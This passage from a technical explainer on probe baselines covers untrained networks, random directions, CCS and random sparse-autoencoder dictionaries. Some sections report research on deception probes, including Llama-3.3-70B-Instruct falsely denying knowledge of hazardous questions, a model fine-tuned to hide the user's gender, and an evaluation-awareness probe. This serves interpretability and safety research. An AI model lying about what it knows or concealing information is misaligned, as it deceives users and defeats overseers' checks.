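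The objection is much weaker when two probes read the same layer. Both then have the same information about word identity, so a difference in control accuracy comes from the probes. The comparison between the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer is therefore convincing evidence about memorisation, while the comparison between layers leaves two explanations open.

To decide between them, a researcher can score the real task separately on words that are not in the training set. Memorised tags don't help with these words, so if layer 2 overtakes layer 1 on them, that supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation. The researcher can also test words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb, because the probe needs context to tag them correctly. For a truth probe, the equivalent is to test on countries or topics absent from training. In each case, reporting real and control accuracy side by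 side helps, because the difference alone does not show which one changed.

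## Testing the probe on untrained networks and random features

Unlike a control task, an untrained-network baseline keeps the real labels and randomises the network's weights, which tests how much of the probe's score depends on the network's training. Alain and Bengio's digit experiment showed that such baselines can be surprisingly strong. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) credits Jarrett and colleagues with the first such result in computer vision, which was that a linear combination of features from an untrained one-layer convolutional network did about as well as fully trained networks.

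### Why random features can support an accurate probe

A random feature is a function of the input whose parameters are drawn at random and then stay fixed. In a 2007 paper, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht studied features such as $\psi(x)=\sqrt{2}\cos(w^\top x+b)$, with random w and b. Each is a wave across the input space with its own direction and wavelength. A single wave is nearly useless for predicting a property, but a weighted sum of many waves can approximate a wide range of functions, and a linear probe computes such a sum.

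The range of functions depends on a measure of similarity between inputs. Suppose each input has d random features, all divided by √d. As d grows, the dot product between the feature vectors of two inputs x and x′ approaches a fixed value κ(x, x′), called the kernel. For the waves above, κ is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The kernel's function space contains every weighted sum of similarities to fixed inputs, and the limits of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which is large if the function changes a lot between inputs whose similarity under κ is high.

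Kutluozen and colleagues use this theory to bound the number of random features that a linear probe needs. Suppose the property consists of k numbers, each of which is a function in the kernel's space with a norm of at most R, and no feature ever exceeds K in size. If

$$d\ge\frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout of the d random features predicts the property with a mean squared error of at most ε. For one number with R² = 5, the waves above (K² = 2) and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 features.

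The proof uses the fact that any function in the space is an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Averaging over only the d features drawn gives an estimate of that function. Because the draws are independent, the estimate's expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. Adding up the errors for the k numbers and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound.

A few thousand random features may still be too few for detecting truth or deception. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is in Finland" is false, but the sentences differ by only one word. If the kernel assigns high similarity to sentences that share most of their words, R may be very large. The bound also applies only loosely to the features of a deep untrained network, which are not independent draws because they share earlier layers.

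The proposition also guarantees only that a readout exists. The coefficients in the proof come from the target function, whereas a probe has to estimate them from N labelled examples. For example, if a million statements are labelled by coin toss and the kernel treats any two of them as completely dissimilar, the labels have R² = 1,000,000. With enough random features, an accurate readout of all million labels then exists, but a probe trained on 500 of the statements would label only about half of the others correctly. Evaluators can't tell from the theory how well a random baseline will do on a small dataset, so they have to run one.

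### How to run the baseline

1. Build the same architecture with freshly initialised weights, following the original training code's initialisation if it is public.
2. Run the same examples through it, with the same tokeniser, layer, token position and pooling.
3. Repeat the whole probing procedure on these activations, including preprocessing and any choice of layer, and tune the penalty separately.
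4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with several random seeds, and report the mean and the range.
5. Compare the trained and untrained networks on the same test items, one property at a time.

The earlier matching checklist also applies here, and an untrained network meets most of it automatically because it has the same layers and the same d. But it keeps one product of training data, the tokeniser. Developers usually fit a tokeniser to a large body of text, so common words get their own tokens and rare words break into pieces.

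Several seeds are necessary because each random network produces different features, and a single seed can't show how much the results vary. The variation can be small. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) tested untrained networks on microscopy images, scoring how many known biological relationships their features recovered. On one benchmark, a small convolutional network had an average recall of 0.284, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across three seeds. For untrained vision transformers, average recall stayed between 0.17 and 0.20 when the size, patch size or layer changed. The spread may well be larger with a few hundred labelled examples.

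The untrained networks can also provide a significance test. It works like a permutation test, with untrained networks in place of shuffled labels, so 19 of them are enough to reach p = 0.05 if the trained network beats them all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for tests of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that appeared to predict social emotions. The paper gives a similar example with a randomly initialised BERT, where a probe trained on 300 sentences from film reviews predicted their sentiment better than chance. That result could be significant in a test with shuffled labels, because the activations do carry information about the labels, but it would not be significant in a comparison with other random networks.

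A small p-value doesn't mean that training has a large effect. With thousands of test items, the trained network may beat all 19 untrained ones by only half a percentage point, so the size of the gap matters more than the p-value.

### Which weights to randomise

Methods of randomising a network differ in how much of the trained network they preserve. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these methods on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the initial weights.

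| Baseline | What it keeps | What the trained network's lead can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh or original initial weights | Architecture and tokeniser | Anything that training changed |
| Gaussian weights with the trained mean and variance | Also the scale of each weight matrix | Everything in the weights except their scale |
| Shuffled weights | Also the exact values in each matrix, including outliers | The arrangement of the weights |
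| Random layers on trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | The layers above the embeddings |
| Random projection of the raw input | The input only | Architecture and training together |

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each variant and scored how well a language model could explain the resulting features. In many settings, randomised networks scored about the same as the trained one. Networks whose random weights matched the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than networks with the original initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Their results are for autoencoders, but the same problem can affect probes. A separately tuned penalty corrects for the overall scale of the activations,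 but not for how scale affects the way layers mix their inputs.

Shuffling the weights also preserves the few very large values that a Gaussian draw would lose. The forum participant who probed LLaMA-2-13B used this method. Keeping the trained embeddings also makes the baseline stricter, because they already place related words near each other. If a probe on random layers above these embeddings scores as well as one on the fully trained network, that score requires only information about single words and a random mixture of it.

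Heap and colleagues also drew a new random vector every time a token occurred. Like the random vectors discussed earlier, this variant gives only a chance level.

A network with fresh initial weights is the natural first baseline for most claims about training. If the probe scores higher on the trained network, the variant with trained embeddings can show whether the difference depends on training in the upper layers.

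An untrained language model can support a better-than-chance probe because each token has its own random embedding vector, which is the same wherever the token occurs. With typical initial weights, attention is spread almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so the activations at the last position contain roughly the average of those tokens' vectors, passed through random maps. This is close to a random projection of word counts. A probe can learn from it which words go with which label, but little about word order or meaning.

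*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its own results. Its method looks for activation dimensions that detect a concept, without training a classifier. In three language models, the average score ranged from 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and from 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights. The paper attributes the random-weight scores being above 0.50 to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projection. It used one random seed for each model.

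The gap can be much wider for trained probes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used linear probes to separate the two sides of 164 conceptual contrasts in a language model's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. In the untrained model, the median accuracy was 0.653, and it was 0.802 for 31 contrasts that the probes read from hidden units. Shuffled labels gave 0.50, which understates what a probe can do on an untrained network. The median was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at later ones. Training clearly made these contrasts easier to read, but accuracy was already so high at the first trained checkpoint that the probes could show little about what changed afterwards.

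### Trained and untrained vision models

In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues described earlier, about 100 random features were enough to match a trained network. The team drew the two hidden variables at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random waves, then through a two-layer ReLU network with between 4 and 1,024 units. The simulation used 8,000 training points, far more than it had features, so it tested whether a readout exists and not whether a probe could find it from a small sample.

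They then tested DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained without labels. They drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and used ridge probes to predict each figure's horizontal position and depth, 12 numbers in all. They trained the probes on a 768-dimensional summary vector from the last layer, using 5,000 images in each of two drawing styles.

With the same fixed penalty, the pretrained network reached an average R² of 0.88 and the untrained network 0.33. With penalties tuned by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. Total feature variance was 14 to 29 times lower in the untrained encoders, so the fixed penalty restrained their probes much more. The penalty therefore accounted for 0.30 of the original 0.55 gap, rather than pretraining.

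The remaining gap depends on model size. For the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, which have 384, 768 and 1,024 features, the untrained networks scored 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74, and the pretrained ones scored 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91. The gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17, as random-feature theory suggests it should, although the versions differ in more than width. Architecture and initialisation also matter. Three other untrained transformers with 768 features scored between 0.45 and 0.58, while an untrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 2,048 features, scored 0.95, slightly above its pretrained counterpart's 0.93. Using a random baseline from a different architecture could therefore greatly distort the estimated effect of training in either direction.

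An average over properties can also hide where training helped. With the fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.41 on the positions of people and only 0.17 on those of the smaller animals, while the pretrained one scored 0.89 and 0.87. In an earlier set of images, each showing one cartoon face, the untrained network predicted the face's position, size and skin colour about as well as the pretrained one. It mostly failed on small details such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, with an R² of at most 0.23, while the pretrained network reached 0.67 to 0.99.

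In the most revealing comparison, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes directly to the raw images, without a network. They shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and tested the cartoon scenes and three standard sets of synthetic or staged images. The scores below are for DINOv3-B/16 with tuned penalties.

| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained network | Pretrained network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartoon scenes | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
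| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On the cartoon scenes, the pretrained network beats the untrained one by a wide margin, but a probe on the pixels beats both. A linear probe can already recover the positions almost perfectly from the pixels. The untrained network lost part of this signal, and the pretrained one preserved more of it. The pretrained network clearly improves on the pixels only on MPI3D-realistic. So a lead over an untrained network shows that the property is easier to read with trained weights than with random ones, but not that training made it readable.

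The pixel probe has 3,072 coordinates and the network probe has 768, so their capacities differ. Randomly projecting the pixels to 768 dimensions would make them equal. For text, the equivalent is to give each token a fixed random vector with d coordinates and average the vectors over the text.

### How much of the representation the property takes up

If a random network can support an accurate probe, the probe's accuracy can't show whether the property is a prominent part of the representation or a faint pattern that a linear readout happens to recover. Kutluozen and colleagues propose reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the property z from the representation h, they predict h from z and measure how much of its variance this explains:

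$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-Wz-c\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}h\rVert^2},$$

where W and c minimise the numerator. They call this reverse predictivity. A value near 1 means that the representation consists of little besides the property. A value near 0 means that most of its variance has no linear relationship to the property, even if an ordinary probe is perfectly accurate.

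The two synthetic representations used earlier illustrate the difference. Both allow at most 84% accuracy, and in each the class means contribute a variance of 1. The noise contributes a variance of 16 in the compact representation and 4,096 in the diffuse one. Reverse predictivity is therefore 1/17, or 5.9%, for the compact representation and 1/4,097, or 0.02%, for the diffuse one. This measure reflects the spread of variance that makes the diffuse representation hard to learn from.

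In the simulation, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for wide untrained networks. It was 0.99 for the network trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.78 for the one trained without weight decay. Ordinary probes had an R² of about 1 in all three cases. On the cartoon scenes, reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained one. Tuning the penalty, which had doubled the untrained network's ordinary R², changed these values by less than 0.005.

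Reverse predictivity has an advantage when labels are scarce. It predicts each coordinate of h from only k numbers, so the regression has k + 1 weights per coordinate however large d is, and it can be fit even when N < d. It still needs held-out data, because with 100 examples even a meaningless label explains about 1% of the training variance, which would be far more than the true value for the diffuse representation.

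Raw reverse predictivity is hard to interpret because it has a ceiling. Twelve numbers can explain at most as much variance as the 12 largest principal components. For the pretrained DINOv3, that ceiling is 61% in one of the drawing styles. In that style, the pretrained network reached 35% of its ceiling, and the untrained network reached 5% of its own. For a single true-or-false label, the ceiling is the share of variance explained by the largest component, so a truth probe's reverse predictivity may be tiny even in a network that represents truth very cleanly.

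High reverse predictivity also doesn't prove that a network learned anything. The untrained DINOv3 scored much higher than the pretrained one on both dSprites (0.61 against 0.09) and 3D Shapes (0.67 against 0.11). These datasets show one object against a plain background, so a few properties account for much of the variation between images. Raw pixels score 0.84 on 3D Shapes, and a random network whose features stay close to its input will score highly too.

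The result can even depend on how the researcher encodes the properties. An angle, for instance, can be encoded as a single number or as a sine and a cosine. In two of six combinations of transformer and standard dataset, changing the encoding changed whether the result favoured the pretrained or the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that a comparison is meaningful only for a fully specified set of properties and one encoding. The comparison also provides little evidence of what the network uses, since a network may rely heavily on a direction with very little variance. It is a worthwhile supplement to a probe score but would be a poor replacement for one.

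### A tie in a drug-discovery model

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found an almost complete tie. They studied SynFlowNet, which designs molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions. It is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce varied candidates with high rewards, in this case high scores on a standard measure of drug-likeness. The team used linear probes on the network's 256-dimensional representations of 32,054 molecules to predict 11 properties, such as size, polarity and whether the molecule contains a halogen.

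Probes on the trained network reached an R² of 0.996 for molecular size and 0.59 for drug-likeness, and an AUROC of 1.000 for halogens. Shuffled labels gave an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52, so nothing suggested leakage. The researchers then ran the same probes on the same molecules, using the same architecture with random weights. On every property, the untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one. For drug-likeness, the property the network had been trained to optimise, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586. For size and weight, the untrained network scored slightly higher.

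The tie probably arises because every property follows from the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, which both networks receive as input along with a detailed description of each atom. A shortage of examples does not explain it, since about 25,600 training molecules are ample for 256 features. A probe on chemical descriptors and fingerprints, with no network, did better than the trained network on four of the 11 properties, including flexibility, where its R² was 0.202 higher.

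That last comparison depended on how the data were split. When the researchers split the data so that no molecular skeleton appeared in both the training and test sets, the descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, and the trained network moved slightly ahead. They caution against treating this as evidence of learning, because they tested the untrained network only on the random split and it might have the same advantage. They also used only one random initialisation and did not repeat their separate probes for functional groups on the untrained network. These gaps don't undermine the main result, because another seed is unlikely to turn such small differences into a substantial effect of training.

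A S and colleagues had lost the trained network's weights and had only its stored activations. They could still run the control because it needs only the architecture and the inputs. For published probes on open models, the control usually takes a few more forward passes.

### What a tie means

A tie between the trained and untrained networks shows that this probe, applied to this property, does not detect what training changed. A S and colleagues interpret their result similarly. Only the trained SynFlowNet generates good molecules, so training changed something that their probes did not detect. When the scores tie, a high probe score is not evidence that the network learned the property.

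A trained network can represent and use a property even if a probe reads it equally well from the untrained network. Consider a network trained to report whether a text begins with the word "Yes". A probe on the first token's activations would be perfectly accurate before and after training, because the input already contains the answer. Training makes every output depend on this information, but showing that requires an experiment that changes the activations and observes the output.

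Some ties between trained and untrained networks also disappear under a harder test. On the cartoon faces, probes on both networks predicted face size about equally well when the training and test images covered the same range. When the probes were trained on a limited range of sizes and had to predict sizes outside it, R² was 0.96 for the pretrained network and 0.20 for the untrained one. The untrained network did better on skin-colour saturation, however, both inside and outside the training range.

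If both networks score close to 100%, as they did for halogens, the test is too easy to show a difference. A harder property or a new kind of input may separate them. If both are close to chance, the probe may have had too few labelled examples.

### Baselines that use only the text

A probe that outperforms the untrained-network baseline may still rely on surface cues that training made easier to extract. An untrained language model is a rather weak test for such cues because it scrambles the word counts before they reach the probe. A classifier that receives the words directly is usually a stricter test, and a claim that a language model represents something beyond the wording needs both comparisons.

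*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with text classifiers on requests to AI assistants. The probes predicted whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. They were trained on 1,600 requests, using activations from four open models recorded before the model wrote anything. On 920 test requests, the probes got all three answers right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Classifiers based on word counts, letter sequences or sentence embeddings reached 83% to 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy could be matched from the text alone.

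The team then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but also gives the figure that the user asks for. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text classifiers' to 36–39%. The probes' lead of about 20 points or more is good evidence that they use more than the cues available to those classifiers, but their drop of over 30 points shows that they also rely on misleading cues. Choo and colleagues did not test untrained networks, but random weights are unlikely to explain the lead, because an untrained model would provide little information beyond the same words.

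## Comparing a probe with random directions and random subspaces

A random-direction baseline keeps the trained network's activations and replaces only the probe's weights, to test whether the property lies along the direction that the probe found. Baselines that use untrained networks or text classifiers instead replace the activations with other features.

### How to run the baseline

1. Draw d numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The result is a unit vector u that is equally likely to point in any direction.
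2. Preprocess the test activations as for the probe, and compute $u^\top h$ for each example.
3. Compute the AUROC of these values on the same test items as the probe's.
4. Repeat with about 1,000 vectors. Report the range that contains the central 95% of the AUROCs, and the share of vectors that match or beat the probe.

If the researcher picked the probe's layer by its score, each repetition should pick its best layer too.

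The average AUROC of random directions is almost uninformative, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. The average is near 0.5 whether every direction scores 0.5 or half score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Measuring accuracy requires a threshold and a sign, and the researcher should choose both on training examples. On 100 test items, using the test labels to choose the sign raises the average accuracy of a direction unrelated to the labels from 50% to 54%.

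### Why a random direction can beat chance

Suppose again that two equally common classes have means μ and −μ and noise with covariance Σ. Along a random unit vector u, the squared distance of each class mean from zero is on average $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/d$, and the noise variance is on average $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The number of coordinates cancels when we compare the two. If the noise covers more than a handful of directions and u has the better of its two signs, the average accuracy is approximately

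$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}.$$

In the compact representation, with unit noise in 16 dimensions, the fraction is 1/4 and the average accuracy is about 58%. In the diffuse one, with unit noise in 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is 1/64 and the average is about 50.5%. The best possible accuracy is 84% in both.

The same fraction determines reverse predictivity, which is the share of the activations' variance that the property explains. Random directions therefore score well when the property explains much of that variance. For their scores to average 75%, the difference between the classes would have to account for half of the variance.

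A single random direction can score much higher or lower than the average. With a large test set, the central 95% of random AUROCs runs from about 0.25 to 0.75 in the compact representation and from 0.48 to 0.52 in the diffuse one. An AUROC of 0.70 is therefore within the random range for the compact representation but well above it for the diffuse one.

Random directions drawn from the activations' own covariance are a useful baseline alongside uniform ones. Each is made by multiplying every centred training activation by its own random normal number, adding the results and rescaling the sum to length 1. If one principal direction has 100 times the variance of another, it contributes about 10 times as much to the scores under a uniform draw and about 100 times as much under a covariance draw. When the labels are meaningless, a difference-in-means probe behaves like a covariance draw, because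 it too is a randomly weighted sum of activations. In the compact representation, covariance draws raise the average accuracy from 58% to just over 60%.

### Random probes and contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to find a truth direction without labels. It turns each question into two texts, one that answers yes and one that answers no. It then trains a linear probe whose probabilities for the two texts, $p^+$ and $p^-$, minimise

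$$\min(p^+,p^-)^2+(p^++p^--1)^2,$$

averaged over the questions. The second term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the first makes the probe confident. A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so the original evaluation reversed the predictions whenever accuracy fell below 50%.

In a forum post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes at their random initial weights, without training them. He used UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict text, and kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%. Reversing the predictions can't explain much of this, since it adds only a few points to the accuracy of a meaningless direction unless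 the test set is tiny. The paired texts probably helped. A CCS prediction combines the scores for both versions of a question, which cancels much of the variance they share, so the truth of the answer can account for more of what remains.

Roger concluded that future work should compare its probes with random ones instead of with 50% accuracy. Burns agreed in a comment on the post, but argued that CCS did beat random probes by a huge margin, since a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate to a fifth. He also doubted that random directions would do so well for most models and datasets, and took their success here as further evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient. The variance formula supports this last point, since random directions cannot average 75% unless the property, or something closely correlated with it, is prominent in the activations.

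Roger also tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. He ran CCS 20 times, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction from the activations lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Removing the difference between the class means instead lowered it to about 50%.

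These results are compatible. Suppose that every true statement's activations are (1, 1, …, 1) and every false statement's are (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate separates the classes perfectly, and the coordinate axes are orthogonal, but removing the single direction (1, 1, …, 1) destroys all the information about which class a statement belongs to. Burns similarly argued that two well-separated clusters leave room for many separating planes, so 20 good directions need not be 20 different truth-like features. But because other directions also work, the CCS direction can't be treated as *the* truth direction.

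Outperforming random directions also doesn't show which property a direction tracks. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions of CCS, and describes experiments in which unsupervised methods found a prominent feature other than knowledge.

### Ten random directions or a thousand

Heidari and colleagues compared their probe for evaluation awareness with random directions. At each layer they drew ten directions, one per random seed, and scored each on 200 prompts, half from a benchmark and half from real users. The random directions' average AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, and their scores varied little. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, well outside this spread. But ten draws are too few to estimate the cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions, and a probe that scores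 higher than all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

The same study also tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicts how openly the model's output refers to being tested, using a stricter baseline. For each model, the team compared the probe's highest rank correlation at any layer with the maximum over several random directions. The probe's peak was lower than this baseline in four of the six models and only slightly higher in the other two, at 0.188 against 0.134 and 0.159 against 0.124. Without the baseline, a correlation of 0.188 over 1,000 prompts would have looked like solid evidence that the probe's score predicts these references.

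*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) scored 1,000 random unit vectors on each test set and used the central 95% of their AUROCs as a band. One test set contains Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's replies when asked whether it knew the answer to a hazardous question. It has 139 lies, nearly all false denials of knowledge, and 2,000 honest replies. On this set, the upper edge of the random band was 0.926. The edge would be about 0.55 for a test set of this size if the labels were unrelated to the activations.

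The band is probably wide because the lies and honest answers are worded differently. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Denials and other replies probably differ along many directions, so a random direction can easily pick up the difference.

Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The band's upper edge fell to 0.733. Chance alone would put it at about 0.58, so random directions still distinguished the lies from the honest denials to some extent, perhaps through the different topics of their questions.

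The team tested two kinds of direction. A persona direction is the model's average activation while it plays deceptive characters minus its average while it plays honest ones. The three main persona directions scored 0.712 to 0.721 on the identical replies. These scores would look like moderate success against a chance level of 0.5, but they are inside the band. A knowledge direction comes from placing the same scripted denial after questions that the model can answer and after questions that nobody can. It scored 0.793, which is above the band.

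On a model fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861, against an upper edge of 0.824. This is weaker evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for its score began at 0.817, below that edge, and the direction scored only 0.440 in the corresponding fine-tune of a Mistral model.

Uniform random vectors may still be too easy to beat, because a persona direction is built from real activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also drew 35 unrelated roles at random, put the model through the same role-play and split the roles arbitrarily into two groups, 99 times. Unlike uniform vectors, these random contrasts test the choice of roles. The main persona direction averaged 0.899 over five sets of lies, above the random contrasts' upper edge of 0.814, but on the denial-of-knowledge set it scored 0.912, below their upper edge of 0.938. The team had also added ten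 roles to an earlier set of personas, which raised the five-set average by 0.101, but adding random roles to random contrasts often raised their average as much.

### Giving random directions the use of the labels

A fitted probe uses N labels to set d weights, while a random direction uses labels only to choose its sign, if at all. A probe's lead over a typical random direction therefore shows mainly that the labels helped. With 100 training examples, the difference-in-means probe reaches 82% on the compact representation, and the average random direction with the right sign reaches 58%. Much of this 24-point lead comes from the probe's use of the labels.

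A fairer baseline draws K random directions, picks the best one and its sign on the training examples, and scores only that one on the test items. In the compact representation with N = 100, the best of 1,000 directions, chosen by the difference between the projected class means divided by the spread within the classes, reaches about 75% on new data, which reduces the probe's lead to about seven points. In the diffuse representation, the chosen direction stays at about 50%, while the probe reaches 56%. Picking one direction from 1,000 still uses far less of the information in the labels than fitting 4,096 weights does, so researchers should report K.

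As with layers, the researcher has to choose the direction on one set of items and score it on another. When the activations carry no signal, the best of 1,000 independent random directions averages about 66% accuracy on the 100 balanced items used to choose it, or 67% if the researcher also picks each direction's sign. This gain over chance is smaller when most of the variance lies in a few dimensions, because many of the directions then make similar predictions.

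The same problem can make a real probe look bad. If a researcher compares a probe's held-out accuracy with that of whichever of 1,000 random directions does best on the test items, the baseline has an advantage because it was chosen using those items and the probe was not.

When a claim is about a small subspace instead of a single direction, the fair comparison is a probe fitted inside a random subspace of the same size. The researcher draws k random vectors, replaces each activation with its k projections onto them, and trains and tunes the same kind of probe on those k numbers. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores to compare with the score from the chosen subspace. For example, Al Zami and colleagues fitted a probe to the three main components of a set of persona activations. Its average AUROC was 0.639 when it was trained on one dataset and tested on others. A natural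 baseline is a probe fitted to three random directions, with one set of draws made uniformly and another from the activations' covariance.

With plenty of labelled examples, a probe restricted to four random dimensions of the compact representation can reach about 68% accuracy on average, because the four projections preserve about a quarter of the squared class separation. In the diffuse representation, it can reach only about 51%. If a chosen four-dimensional subspace supported 70% accuracy, that would be close to the random average for the compact representation but far above it for the diffuse one.

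### Random dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Choosing the best of many directions is also common with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs h from it:

$$z=f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one concept.

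To test whether good scores show that this has happened, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three partly random versions of the sparse autoencoder (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The frozen-decoder version fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the rest. The soft-frozen-decoder version lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. The frozen-encoder version fixes $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ at random values, so training can adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

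They trained all of these on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. The activations have 2,304 coordinates, and each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The scores below are averages over three seeds for one common type of autoencoder. Each baseline's scores come from its better method of drawing the random values.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
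|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

For probing with one latent, the researchers found the latent whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trained a probe on that latent alone. Accuracy was 0.69 for the frozen decoder and 0.72 for the trained autoencoder, with chance at 0.50. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing other facts. The researchers also had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted when the latent was active. On this test, the best random version scored 0.87 and the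 trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of latents accounts for much of the probing result, since some of the tens of thousands will correlate with any concept by chance. In the compact representation, for example, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 80% on new data, close to the limit of 84%, if the researcher had enough labelled examples to identify it.

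The three baselines are less random than they may appear. A probe on latents reads the encoder's output, and the encoder is still trained when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the better random-feature baseline for probing, and it trails the trained version by eight points rather than three. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its cosine limit of 0.8 suggests. A unit vector made of 0.8 times its starting point and 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it satisfies the limit, and a similarity of 0.6 with a feature is very large in 2,304 dimensions. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score fell to 0.681, and with a completely frozen decoder it was 0.554.

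No single random version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. With three seeds each, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, they beat the best baseline in one-latent probing by about five points for one type of autoencoder and nearly eight for another. Training therefore improves the scores, but the paper is still right to conclude, more narrowly, that a score of 0.72 means little by itself if a partly random dictionary reaches 0.64 to 0.69.

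The experiment also supports drawing random directions in more than one way. Drawing the frozen decoder's directions from the activations' covariance raised its one-latent probing score from 0.669 to 0.692, but doing the same for the frozen encoder lowered its score from 0.638 to 0.609.

Other work on the same benchmark gives further reason to be cautious about gaps of a few points. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rescored the same autoencoders with new random seeds and found that two of the benchmark's measures should not be used, while the others were noisy and often poor at separating better autoencoders from worse ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one-latent probing scores barely changed when they raised the training data from 5 million tokens to 500 million, even though the dictionary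 changed a lot. The share of latents that closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

Random dictionaries are much weaker on some other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, program code and biomedical vocabularies. Its baseline used a random encoder with 131,072 latents, with the same sparsity as the trained autoencoder and the same practice of giving extra weight to rarely active latents. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. The result may be clearer here because matching compares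 whole sets of active latents, so a random dictionary gains nothing from a few latents that happen to fit a concept.

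## Sweeping the capacity of the probe

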